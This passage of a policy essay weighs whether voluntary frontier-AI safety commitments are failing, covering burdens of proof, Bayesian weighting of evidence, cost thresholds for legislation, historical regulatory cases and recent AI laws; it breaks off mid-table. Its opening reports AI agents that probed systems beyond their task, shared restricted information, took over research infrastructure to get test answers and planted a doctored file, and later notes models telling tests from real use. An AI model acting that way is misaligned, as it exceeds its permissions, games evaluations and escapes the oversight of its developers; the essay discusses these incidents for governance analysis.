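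But better reporting can't explain every increase. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and tests. In one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, agents probed systems outside their assigned task more and more often as training continued. It was also much more common by the end for agents to share information they weren't supposed to. OpenAI searched both early and late records after the fact, so growing attention alone doesn't explain the increase. This evidence comes from one training run at one company, but other developers could search their own records in the same way.

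Ranking companies by how few incidents they report would favor those that never looked for any. It would be fairer to compare companies that use similar monitoring, and to count incidents per thousand test runs by the date they happened. Microsoft proposes that governments require companies to report defined critical incidents but give them a protected way to share near misses, which would reduce the incentive to keep quiet about them.

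### When a near miss is good news

A near miss can show that safeguards work, but only if a safeguard prevented the harm. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment and a firewall blocks it. That is some evidence that the firewall works, but it also shows that the model will try to escape. If the model gets out and happens to do nothing terrible, the company was lucky, and the lack of harm doesn't show that its safeguards work.

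The Hugging Face incident looks more like luck. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and this narrow aim probably limited the damage more than any control did. They also planted a doctored file in OpenAI's own systems that could have given them control of other programs. OpenAI found no evidence that any program loaded the file, but doesn't credit a safeguard with preventing this.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This is a good reason to think that ordinary users face less risk, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself. It is less reassuring about research models, which often run without these protections.

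A near miss also gives a company the chance to fix a problem before it does more harm. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research systems. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and it resumed the tests two days later. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The earlier takeover was a smaller warning, and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after it is stronger evidence that its safeguards were inadequate than the agents' first escape.

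## Who should have to prove what, and how strongly?

Evidence on whether voluntary commitments are working will often be inconclusive, because companies hold most of the records and outsiders usually learn about incidents late. The outcome then depends on who has to prove their case. If critics must prove failure, companies can go on governing themselves for as long as the evidence is unclear. Requiring companies to prove success would make that uncertainty count against them instead.

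### Burden and standard of proof

Whoever has the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses the argument if it is missing. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before one acts on it. Suppose a critic accuses Larch, the hypothetical developer, of launching a model before an outside laboratory had finished testing it. The burden determines whether the critic or Larch has to produce the test dates, and the standard determines how convincing those dates have to be.

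American courts use three standards:

- Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not, or "50 percent plus" in the courts' glossary, which Public.Law's *standard of proof* reproduces. It applies to most civil cases, such as disputes about money.
- Clear and convincing evidence means that a claim is highly probable, according to EBSCO's *Standards of proof*. Courts often require it for accusations of fraud.
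- Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal convictions.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained why these standards differ in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about whether Texas could confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. A standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. When private parties argue over money, a mistake either way is about equally bad, so they share the risk equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk, because it considers convicting an innocent person much worse than letting a guilty one go. The court decided that Texas needed clear and convincing evidence to confine Addington. It didn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists' predictions are so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people would go without the treatment they needed.

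Predictions about frontier AI are at least as uncertain. If a government required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a commitment would fail to prevent a catastrophe, nobody could supply it until the catastrophe had happened.

### Two defaults

One possible default is that companies govern themselves until critics show that this has failed. Laws bind everyone, cost money to follow and are hard to repeal, so it is reasonable to expect people who want one to show that it is needed. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. A company also can't prove that its models will never cause a disaster, so even careful companies would fail if that were the test.

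Under the opposite default, companies keep self-governance only while they can show that it works. The best argument for this is that companies have the information and, under the first default, a reason to withhold it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) illustrates the problem with a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law doesn't specify whether auditors should presume that a tool complies. If they do, the tool passes unless the data prove otherwise, so an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. If they presume that it doesn't comply, the employer has to supply enough data to prove that it does.

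The same incentive would apply to a frontier developer. Suppose a company promises that its model will answer no more than 1% of dangerous requests, when in fact it answers 5%. The company lets an auditor try 20 requests. Even a model that just met the promise would have an 18% chance of answering at least one, so at the usual 5% significance level the auditor needs two bad answers to establish a breach. The chance of getting fewer than two is

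0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 74%.

With 300 requests, the auditor would catch the company about 99% of the time, so the company has a good reason to allow only 20. If the company instead had to prove, with 95% confidence, that it kept its promise, it would need about 300 requests in a row without a bad answer. A company whose model was well within the limit would then want more testing.

In regulating chemicals, the United States put the burden of proof on the regulator, which lacked the information. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained in 2007 that under a 1976 law the EPA had to demonstrate that a chemical posed a risk before regulating it. The EPA even had to demonstrate certain risks before it could make a company run more tests. The Environmental Defense Fund called this a "classic Catch-22" in testimony. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006) reports that the EPA had required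 testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began. The EPA turned to voluntary programmes instead, some of which collected data slowly. The European Union's law generally makes companies provide the data.

The burden of proof may not have been the only problem. Bergeson and Engler (2026) emphasize in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that Congress never clearly required the EPA to review the existing chemicals. But a clearer requirement would not have given the agency the missing data.

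Shifting the burden of proof to companies doesn't always work either. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals to do this, including one that would require developers to present a structured argument that their systems are safe. It proves mathematically that regulators can make such schemes work for some definitions of compliance but not for others.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

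In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and argued that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The same month, in the essay quoted above, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the essay's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties should have been disclosed, but they don't make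 the essay's argument wrong.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a release. Process regulation governs how they go about it, such as by requiring them to register a model or report an incident. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

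After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They recommend "trust but verify", which means drawing on companies' expertise while having outsiders check their claims. One of their examples is ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. They add that they aren't suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

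The two camps support many of the same measures. The 2024 essay already supported more transparency, reporting of harms and possibly a registry of capable models. The California report recommends public disclosure of safety practices, independent assessment, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues list 15 similar measures, and the California report cites their paper in support of policies that generate evidence.

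Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own voluntary safety policy may have no protection, because the company may not have broken any law. The California report suggests that legislators consider covering such cases.

People still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government limits what companies may build or release. They also disagree somewhat about the cost of process rules. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible, since the main risk is some unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments cost more, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures. This is a strong reply to those developers, because a law requiring what a company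 already does should cost it little, but it is weaker for a small company that has promised nothing.

### How much should each piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, can show which evidence deserves the most weight. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the commitments are failing, by whatever definition the parties have agreed. A company then publishes a report on its own conduct that finds no problems. We think there is an 80% chance of such a report if the commitments are failing and a 95% chance if they are working. The new probability that they are failing is

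(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

The same calculation works for other evidence, taking each piece separately:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if failing | Chance of seeing it if working | Probability of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean self-report | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Self-report that admits serious problems | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Clean independent audit | 20% | 90% | 18% |
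| Independent audit that finds serious problems | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Company misses a report it promised | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A clean self-report is weak evidence that a company kept its commitments, because the company would probably have published one even if it hadn't. An admission of failure is much more informative, since companies have little reason to invent problems. The audit is informative only because we assumed the auditor would usually notice a failure. If the company could pick an auditor that approved nearly everyone, a clean audit would be no more informative than a clean self-report.

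The example also shows why the burden and the standard of proof need to be set together. If the standard is only "more likely than not", a company could meet its burden with a clean self-report alone, because the chance that the commitments are working is 54% after such a report. Giving companies the burden would then achieve very little.

Now suppose the standard is "highly probable", taken here to mean 80%, although courts don't fix a number. If companies have the burden, a self-report is no longer enough, but a clean audit is, because it leaves an 82% chance that the commitments are working. If critics have the burden, a missed report isn't enough, but a bad audit is. When the probability of failure is between 20% and 80%, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden loses.

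People who start with different opinions will still have different opinions after seeing the same evidence. If a missed report is three times as likely when the commitments are failing, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of failure should move to 43%, and someone who thought there was an 80% chance should move to 92%. But they can agree on how much more likely failure makes a missed report, and that is often easier to discuss than whose starting estimate was right.

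### Breaches with a common cause

Suppose the company misses three reports. If the misses were independent, each would triple the odds of failure, taking them from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96%. But the company may have missed all three because the one employee who writes them left. In that case, the second and third misses would have followed the first whether or not the commitments were failing, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

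Most real cases are in between. Suppose a second miss has a 90% chance of following the first when the commitments are failing and an 80% chance when they are working. The second miss then raises the probability that they are failing only from 75% to 77%. Anyone listing a company's breaches should therefore ask whether one decision explains several of them. Breaches of different kinds, by different teams or at different companies, are better evidence of a general failure, though even these may share a cause, such as a race to release.

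The same applies to good news. Ten independent clean self-reports would lower the probability of failure to 15%, slightly lower than one clean audit would. But if the same staff write all ten using the same methods, they will probably overlook the same things in each one.

### When a company withholds evidence

Adverse inference is the rule that withheld evidence counts against whoever withholds it. Wang and colleagues applied a strict version when they scored missing public evidence as zero. The European Union has adopted a more careful version for defective products, under which a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The reason, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the rules cover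 products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They concern compensation for people harmed by products, so they don't settle whether a voluntary commitment has failed, but the same reasoning applies to voluntary commitments.

How much a company's silence should count against it depends on whether a company with nothing to hide would also stay silent. Suppose a company, Larch, refuses to publish the dates on which it tested a model. Rivals and hackers could do little with the dates, so a company that tested on time would have little reason to withhold them. We might guess that it would do so 30% of the time, and that a company that tested too late would do so 90% of the time. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that Larch tested too late, its refusal raises that to 75%.

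Suppose Larch refuses to publish details of how it protects its model weights. A company with poor security might refuse 95% of the time, but one with excellent security might refuse 90% of the time, because the details would help thieves. The refusal therefore raises the probability that Larch's security is poor only from 50% to 51%. A strict rule of adverse inference would punish Larch for taking a sensible precaution, or push it into publishing information that makes everyone less safe.

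Confidential review lets a company provide evidence without making its secrets public. The company shows the details to a reviewer who keeps them secret and publishes a conclusion. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that European courts can protect trade secrets in product cases by restricting who sees a document, limiting who attends a hearing or accepting redacted material. Casper and colleagues propose giving redacted documents to the public and unredacted ones to the authorities. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

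Once a company can show its evidence in confidence, secrecy is a much weaker excuse for withholding it. Suppose 60% of companies with poor security would refuse a trustworthy review, but only 10% of those with good security would. If the probability that a company has poor security starts at 50%, a refusal raises it to 86%. This reasoning requires a trustworthy reviewer, because a company with good security could reasonably turn down one who had leaked documents or who worked for a competitor.

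The public also needs a reason to trust the reviewer, who should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion and to list what the company withheld. METR's reviews of Anthropic come fairly close to this, but Transluce's pilot at OpenAI does not, at least for internal-only models.

Another weakness of adverse inference is that a company can't withhold a document it never wrote. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that internal emails about dangers may help an opponent in court. Punishing companies for withholding such records without requiring them to keep any would encourage them to write less down. The rule therefore works best if companies must also document specific things, such as test dates, results and decisions to override a safeguard, so that a missing record counts against them as much as a withheld one.

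*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes giving developers a choice. A developer could keep its practices closed, but it would then have to prove that its model did not cause any of the harms reported against it. If it registered its training practices with a public authority, the authority would instead judge it against a recognized standard. This lets companies decide whether secrecy is worth the burden of proof. However, anyone can report a harm, and disproving a false report might require a developer to keep detailed records of what its users do, which would give them less privacy.

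### Dividing the burden

The burden of proof can depend on the kind of failure. Critics should have to prove erosion and incomplete coverage, since the documents they need are usually public. For breach and inadequacy, critics should have to give a specific reason for concern, such as a launch that seems to have come before the promised tests. The company should then have to produce its records, in confidence if necessary. This way, companies don't have to answer every vague suspicion, but they can't win a dispute by staying silent.

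To show that a promise changed its behavior, a company should have to supply records of what it did before the promise. If it doesn't, it should get no credit for an improvement.

The standard of proof should also depend on the consequences of the finding. Declaring that a named company broke its word can ruin its reputation, and courts often require clear and convincing evidence for comparable accusations of fraud. A rule that makes companies disclose their test results involves no accusation and is fairly easy to reverse, so it needs much less evidence. To justify one, critics should only have to prove that outsiders can't tell whether the commitments have failed. For laws that stop companies from building or releasing a model, the right standard depends on how the harm from acting unnecessarily compares with the harm from waiting too long.

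## What does it cost to wait for harm before legislating?

A government deciding whether to replace voluntary commitments with a law can make two mistakes. It can legislate when self-governance is working, which burdens companies and their customers for little benefit, or wait when self-governance is failing, so that people suffer harm a law would have prevented. The evidence will rarely be good enough to rule out both mistakes, so the government has to consider how much damage each would do.

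### A threshold for acting

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe over the next five years if there is no law, and L the size of the loss. Let r be the share of the expected loss that a law would avert, and C the cost of the law, including the value of any useful products that it delays or prevents. Without the law, the expected loss is p·L. With the law, it is (1 − r)·p·L, and society also pays C. The law is worth passing if

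p·L > (1 − r)·p·L + C,

which simplifies to p·r·L > C. The government should therefore act once p exceeds

p* = C / (r·L).

Suppose a law would cost $10 billion and avert a quarter of the expected loss from a $400 billion catastrophe. Then the break-even probability, p*, is 10 / (0.25 × 400), or 10%. A government that puts the chance of the catastrophe at 15% should pass the law, even though the catastrophe will probably never happen. Requiring proof that the catastrophe is more likely than not would raise the threshold to 50%, five times too high.

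Other figures give very different answers:

| Law | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Loss (L) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 billion | 25% | $400 billion | 10% |
| Larger catastrophe | $10 billion | 25% | $4,000 billion | 1% |
| More expensive law | $60 billion | 25% | $400 billion | 60% |
| Less effective law | $10 billion | 5% | $400 billion | 50% |
| Nearly useless law | $10 billion | 2% | $400 billion | 125%, so never |
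| Cheap disclosure rule | $0.4 billion | 2% | $400 billion | 5% |

The disclosure rule prevents as little harm as the nearly useless law, but its burden is small enough to justify it even when the risk is fairly low.

The formula uses the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the dispute about voluntary commitments is over whether they are failing. To connect the two, suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the commitments are failing and 2% if they are working. In the original example, the law averts $30 billion of expected losses in the first case, so a government that wrongly waits loses $20 billion after allowing for the law's cost. In the second case the law averts only $2 billion, so a government that wrongly legislates wastes $8 billion. Legislating is the better bet if the probability that the commitments are failing exceeds

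8 / (8 + 20) ≈ 29%.

A sceptic might put the chance of a catastrophe at only 12% even if the commitments are failing. Wrongly waiting would then cost just $2 billion, and the threshold would rise to 80%. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence about the companies and still disagree about legislation.

The weakness of this method is that a large enough L can justify almost any law. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) describes academics using the same reasoning about the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. If another crisis would cost trillions of dollars, the act would pay for itself even if it made one only slightly less likely. But GAO points out that this reasoning doesn't show whether the act makes a crisis less likely.

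Economists can estimate r for some banking rules. In models that GAO cites, raising banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, from 7% to 8% of risk-weighted assets reduces the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6% to 3.0%, or by about a third. There is no comparable estimate for a frontier AI law, because there have been no AI catastrophes to build a model from. Supporters of a law therefore need to explain how it would reduce the danger, as well as how bad the danger is.

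### How long a law takes

A government that decides to legislate does not get a law straight away. If the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year and the law takes three years to come into force, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

If the yearly risk starts at 2% and doubles every year, the chance is 13.4%.

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to enter into force, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers was due to start in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. At a risk of 2% a year, a delay that long carries a total risk of about 10%. California was quicker. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, and SB 53 took effect in January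 2026.

Regulators may also need to write detailed rules after a law has passed. According to GAO, by December 2012, more than two years after the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators had not finished the rule requiring firms that turn mortgages into securities to keep some of the risk.

A government that starts legislating today faces the same three-year lag as one that waits, so the 5.9% isn't a result of waiting. Waiting delays the start of the lag, so a government that waits for a first catastrophe will spend the following three years exposed to a second one. A warning sign can trigger a law in time only if it appears at least three years before the harm.

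### The case for waiting

Legislators often learn things while they wait that improve a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. If the EU had passed the act within a year, it would have had no specific rules for the kind of AI that now worries people most.

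AI also changes quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A rule that relies on a particular test can be out of date before it takes effect.

A bad early rule can last a long time. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after studies found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals fed irradiated food. Their caution was reasonable then, but it lasted well after later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The regulators didn't allow the treatment for spices until 1983, and other foods took longer.

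Early rules may also favour established companies. Paperwork and audits costing $5 million a year would hardly matter to a developer with billions in revenue but could put a small competitor out of business. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, but the exemption is safe only if none of them builds a model dangerous enough to need the rules.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Suppose there is a 40% chance that the commitments are failing, which is above the 29% threshold, so the government would legislate if it had to decide today. Suppose also that a year of research would settle the question. There is a 60% chance that waiting would avoid an unnecessary law, for an expected saving of 0.6 × $8 billion = $4.8 billion. There is a 40% chance that waiting would delay a useful law by a year. If the $30 billion of averted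 losses is spread evenly over five years, that delay costs $6 billion, for an expected loss of 0.4 × $6 billion = $2.4 billion. This is less than the expected saving, so in this example the government should wait.

If the research has only a one in four chance of settling the question, waiting is no longer worthwhile, because the average saving falls to $1.2 billion and waiting costs $2.4 billion. So the case for waiting depends on how likely people are to learn something useful in the meantime. Process rules such as incident reporting make that more likely.

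Option value is larger when a decision is hard to reverse, which can be a reason to wait or to legislate early. Companies may spend heavily to comply with a law and can't get the money back if legislators repeal it. But a developer that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. Legislators can make a law easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date.

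### When the evidence comes too late

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people understand the harm a technology does, it has become part of the economy and is expensive to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this partly to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

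In the formula, waiting can raise r, because legislators learn which rules work, but it can also raise C, because more people and businesses come to depend on the technology. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio's report. Those investors will have good reason to resist any law that makes some of the data centres unprofitable.

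Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned that control becomes harder over time. The evidence dilemma would exist even if control stayed easy, because new models can arrive before anyone has understood the previous ones. Testing doesn't fully solve this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

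AI companies have faced this dilemma themselves. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Since they didn't wait for proof of danger, it would be inconsistent for them to insist that governments do. They could fairly reply that a company can remove an unnecessary safeguard in weeks, while a legislature may take years to repeal an unnecessary law, which is a good argument for making laws easy to revise.

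### Investment banks in 2008

American officials reached their verdict on the voluntary supervision of investment banks only after a disaster. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to supervise large investment banks as whole groups, including their unregulated parts. Banks that volunteered could calculate their brokerage businesses' required capital by a different method. Joining also let their European operations avoid EU oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*. The five groups the SEC supervised directly were Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

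In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and JP Morgan agreed to buy it with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In September Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and the Federal Reserve became the main supervisor of the other two investment banks in the programme. On September 26, when the SEC had no investment bank groups left to supervise, its chairman, Christopher Cox, confirmed that the programme was ending. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

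The programme's inadequacy was a bigger problem at Bear Stearns than any breach of its rules. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that the bank collapsed despite complying with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff did not make the bank reduce its risks, even though they knew beforehand that it had borrowed heavily, that its mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits and that the people managing its mortgage risks sometimes lacked expertise.

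The SEC had published criteria for judging the programme, and the watchdog thought the programme might have met them. However, none of the criteria directly concerned the failure of a supervised bank, although the programme's stated goal included protecting the wider financial system. Anyone writing criteria for AI commitments could make the same mistake by counting audits and published reports but leaving out the disasters the commitments are supposed to prevent.

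Cox blamed the banks' freedom to leave and the SEC's lack of legal authority over them. That is probably part of the explanation, since a supervisor has little power over a bank that can leave. It was also convenient for the SEC, whose staff had seen the warning signs and done little about them.

It is unclear how much harm a compulsory scheme would have prevented. GAO cites estimates that the financial crisis cost between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion in lost output. If compulsory supervision had averted 1% of a $5 trillion loss, it would have saved $50 billion. But the watchdog did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and GAO says many factors probably contributed to the crisis. So the case is better evidence of how late a verdict can come than of what an earlier one would have achieved.

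### A century of warnings about asbestos

Governments took much longer to act on asbestos. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), Gee and Greenberg trace the first warning to 1898, when a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. By 1917 the government's factory department had twice looked into the danger and found too little evidence for further action. American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918. A government study in 1930 found that 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a lung disease. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. It adopted a full ban in 1998.

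A Dutch study estimated the effects of part of this delay, starting from the mid-1960s, when most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, the country would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The study was for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues. The savings also leave out the benefits of asbestos, such as fire protection. But Gee and Greenberg note that substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, so the country could have kept many of those benefits without asbestos.

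Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the harm from one generation's exposure, factories had usually become less dusty, so companies could say the danger was in the past. A London doctor made a similar point to a government inquiry in 1906. Nobody could disprove such claims without waiting decades for the next set of results, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make the same argument on a much shorter cycle. By the time an evaluator has shown that a model was dangerous, the developer may have replaced it and can say the new one has better safeguards.

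The government also learned less than it could have during the early decades of waiting. According to Gee and Greenberg, long-term surveys of workers' health and dust levels were already possible around 1900, but nobody carried them out in response to the warnings. The government therefore accepted the harm from waiting without getting the information that might have justified the delay.

### How common are false alarms?

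The agency's 2001 volume can't show how often early warnings are right, because all its case studies are of warnings that governments should have heeded. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation and checked each against scientific reviews. Only four were false alarms by their definition, meaning that a government had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

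About a third of the cases that critics had called false alarms were real risks, including acid rain and global warming. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, the government had never regulated, critics had considered only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless, false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out laws that address a real but small risk at an excessive cost, which is the mistake the formula is meant to prevent. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Still, their work is a good reason to check the details when someone cites a famous example of overregulation.

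The four false alarms varied a lot in cost. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it doesn't have this effect in people. Requiring an unnecessary label costs fairly little, and a government can easily reverse the decision.

The swine flu programme of 1976 was more expensive. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came. The programme cost more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

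The decision may still have been reasonable. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and the 1957 pandemic had cost $7 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a similar loss, the program was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%. Counting the vaccine's side effects would raise that threshold.

One of the government's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The official minutes record no real discussion of this. By one account, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others dismissed the idea during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 the flu had already spread widely when only about a quarter of the doses had been given out. Preparing an AI law and holding it in reserve would involve the same trade-off. It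 could spare a government from imposing an unnecessary law, but it would work only if the law could take effect before the danger arrived.

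## If voluntary commitments fail, does it follow that law would do better?

An argument for legislation has to show both that the voluntary code has failed and that a law would do better. That law must be one a legislature could pass and a regulator could enforce. It is easy to skip the second part of the argument by comparing the existing code with an ideal law.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $400 billion and has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, which makes the expected loss $40 billion. A weak voluntary code averts 5% of that loss, or $2 billion, at almost no cost. Campaigners reasonably call the code a failure and propose a law that would avert 50%, or $20 billion, at a cost of $6 billion. After two years of lobbying, the legislature passes a version that averts 10%, or $4 billion, and costs $3 billion. If companies abandon the code once they have a law to comply with,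 the net benefit falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If they keep the code and its benefit adds to the law's, the net benefit rises to $3 billion. So the case for the law depends on how poorly the code performed, how much of the original proposal the legislature passes, and what happens to the code afterward.

### What survives the legislature

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while the ones that became law mirror what companies already do. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on firms that supply computing power. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave out the shutdown rule.

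Requirements for outside evaluation were also dropped. Legislators added one to SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in July 2025, then removed it before the final version. New York's RAISE Act began with such a requirement and lost it too. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it.

### How the laws use companies' own frameworks

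California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which had been voluntary. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about how it follows its framework or punish employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't set a limit on risk, so each company still chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

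New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents and doesn't protect whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It kept the requirement for outside evaluation that California and New York dropped.

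The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, still have to comply with the Act. The code calls for outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

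None of these laws has much of an enforcement record. New York's isn't in force yet, and the Commission has had its power to fine for only four months. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of violating the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so a watchdog group can't seek them itself.

Californian fines may also be too small to matter. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for a company just above that line, and less for a larger one. A fine of 3% of turnover, by contrast, is 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. However, the fine isn't the only deterrent, because a court finding that a company had violated its own safety framework would also hurt its reputation and might help people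 who sue it.

### Matching the law to the failure

The laws deal much better with some kinds of failure than with others:

| Kind of failure | Legal remedy | What current laws provide |
|---|---|---|
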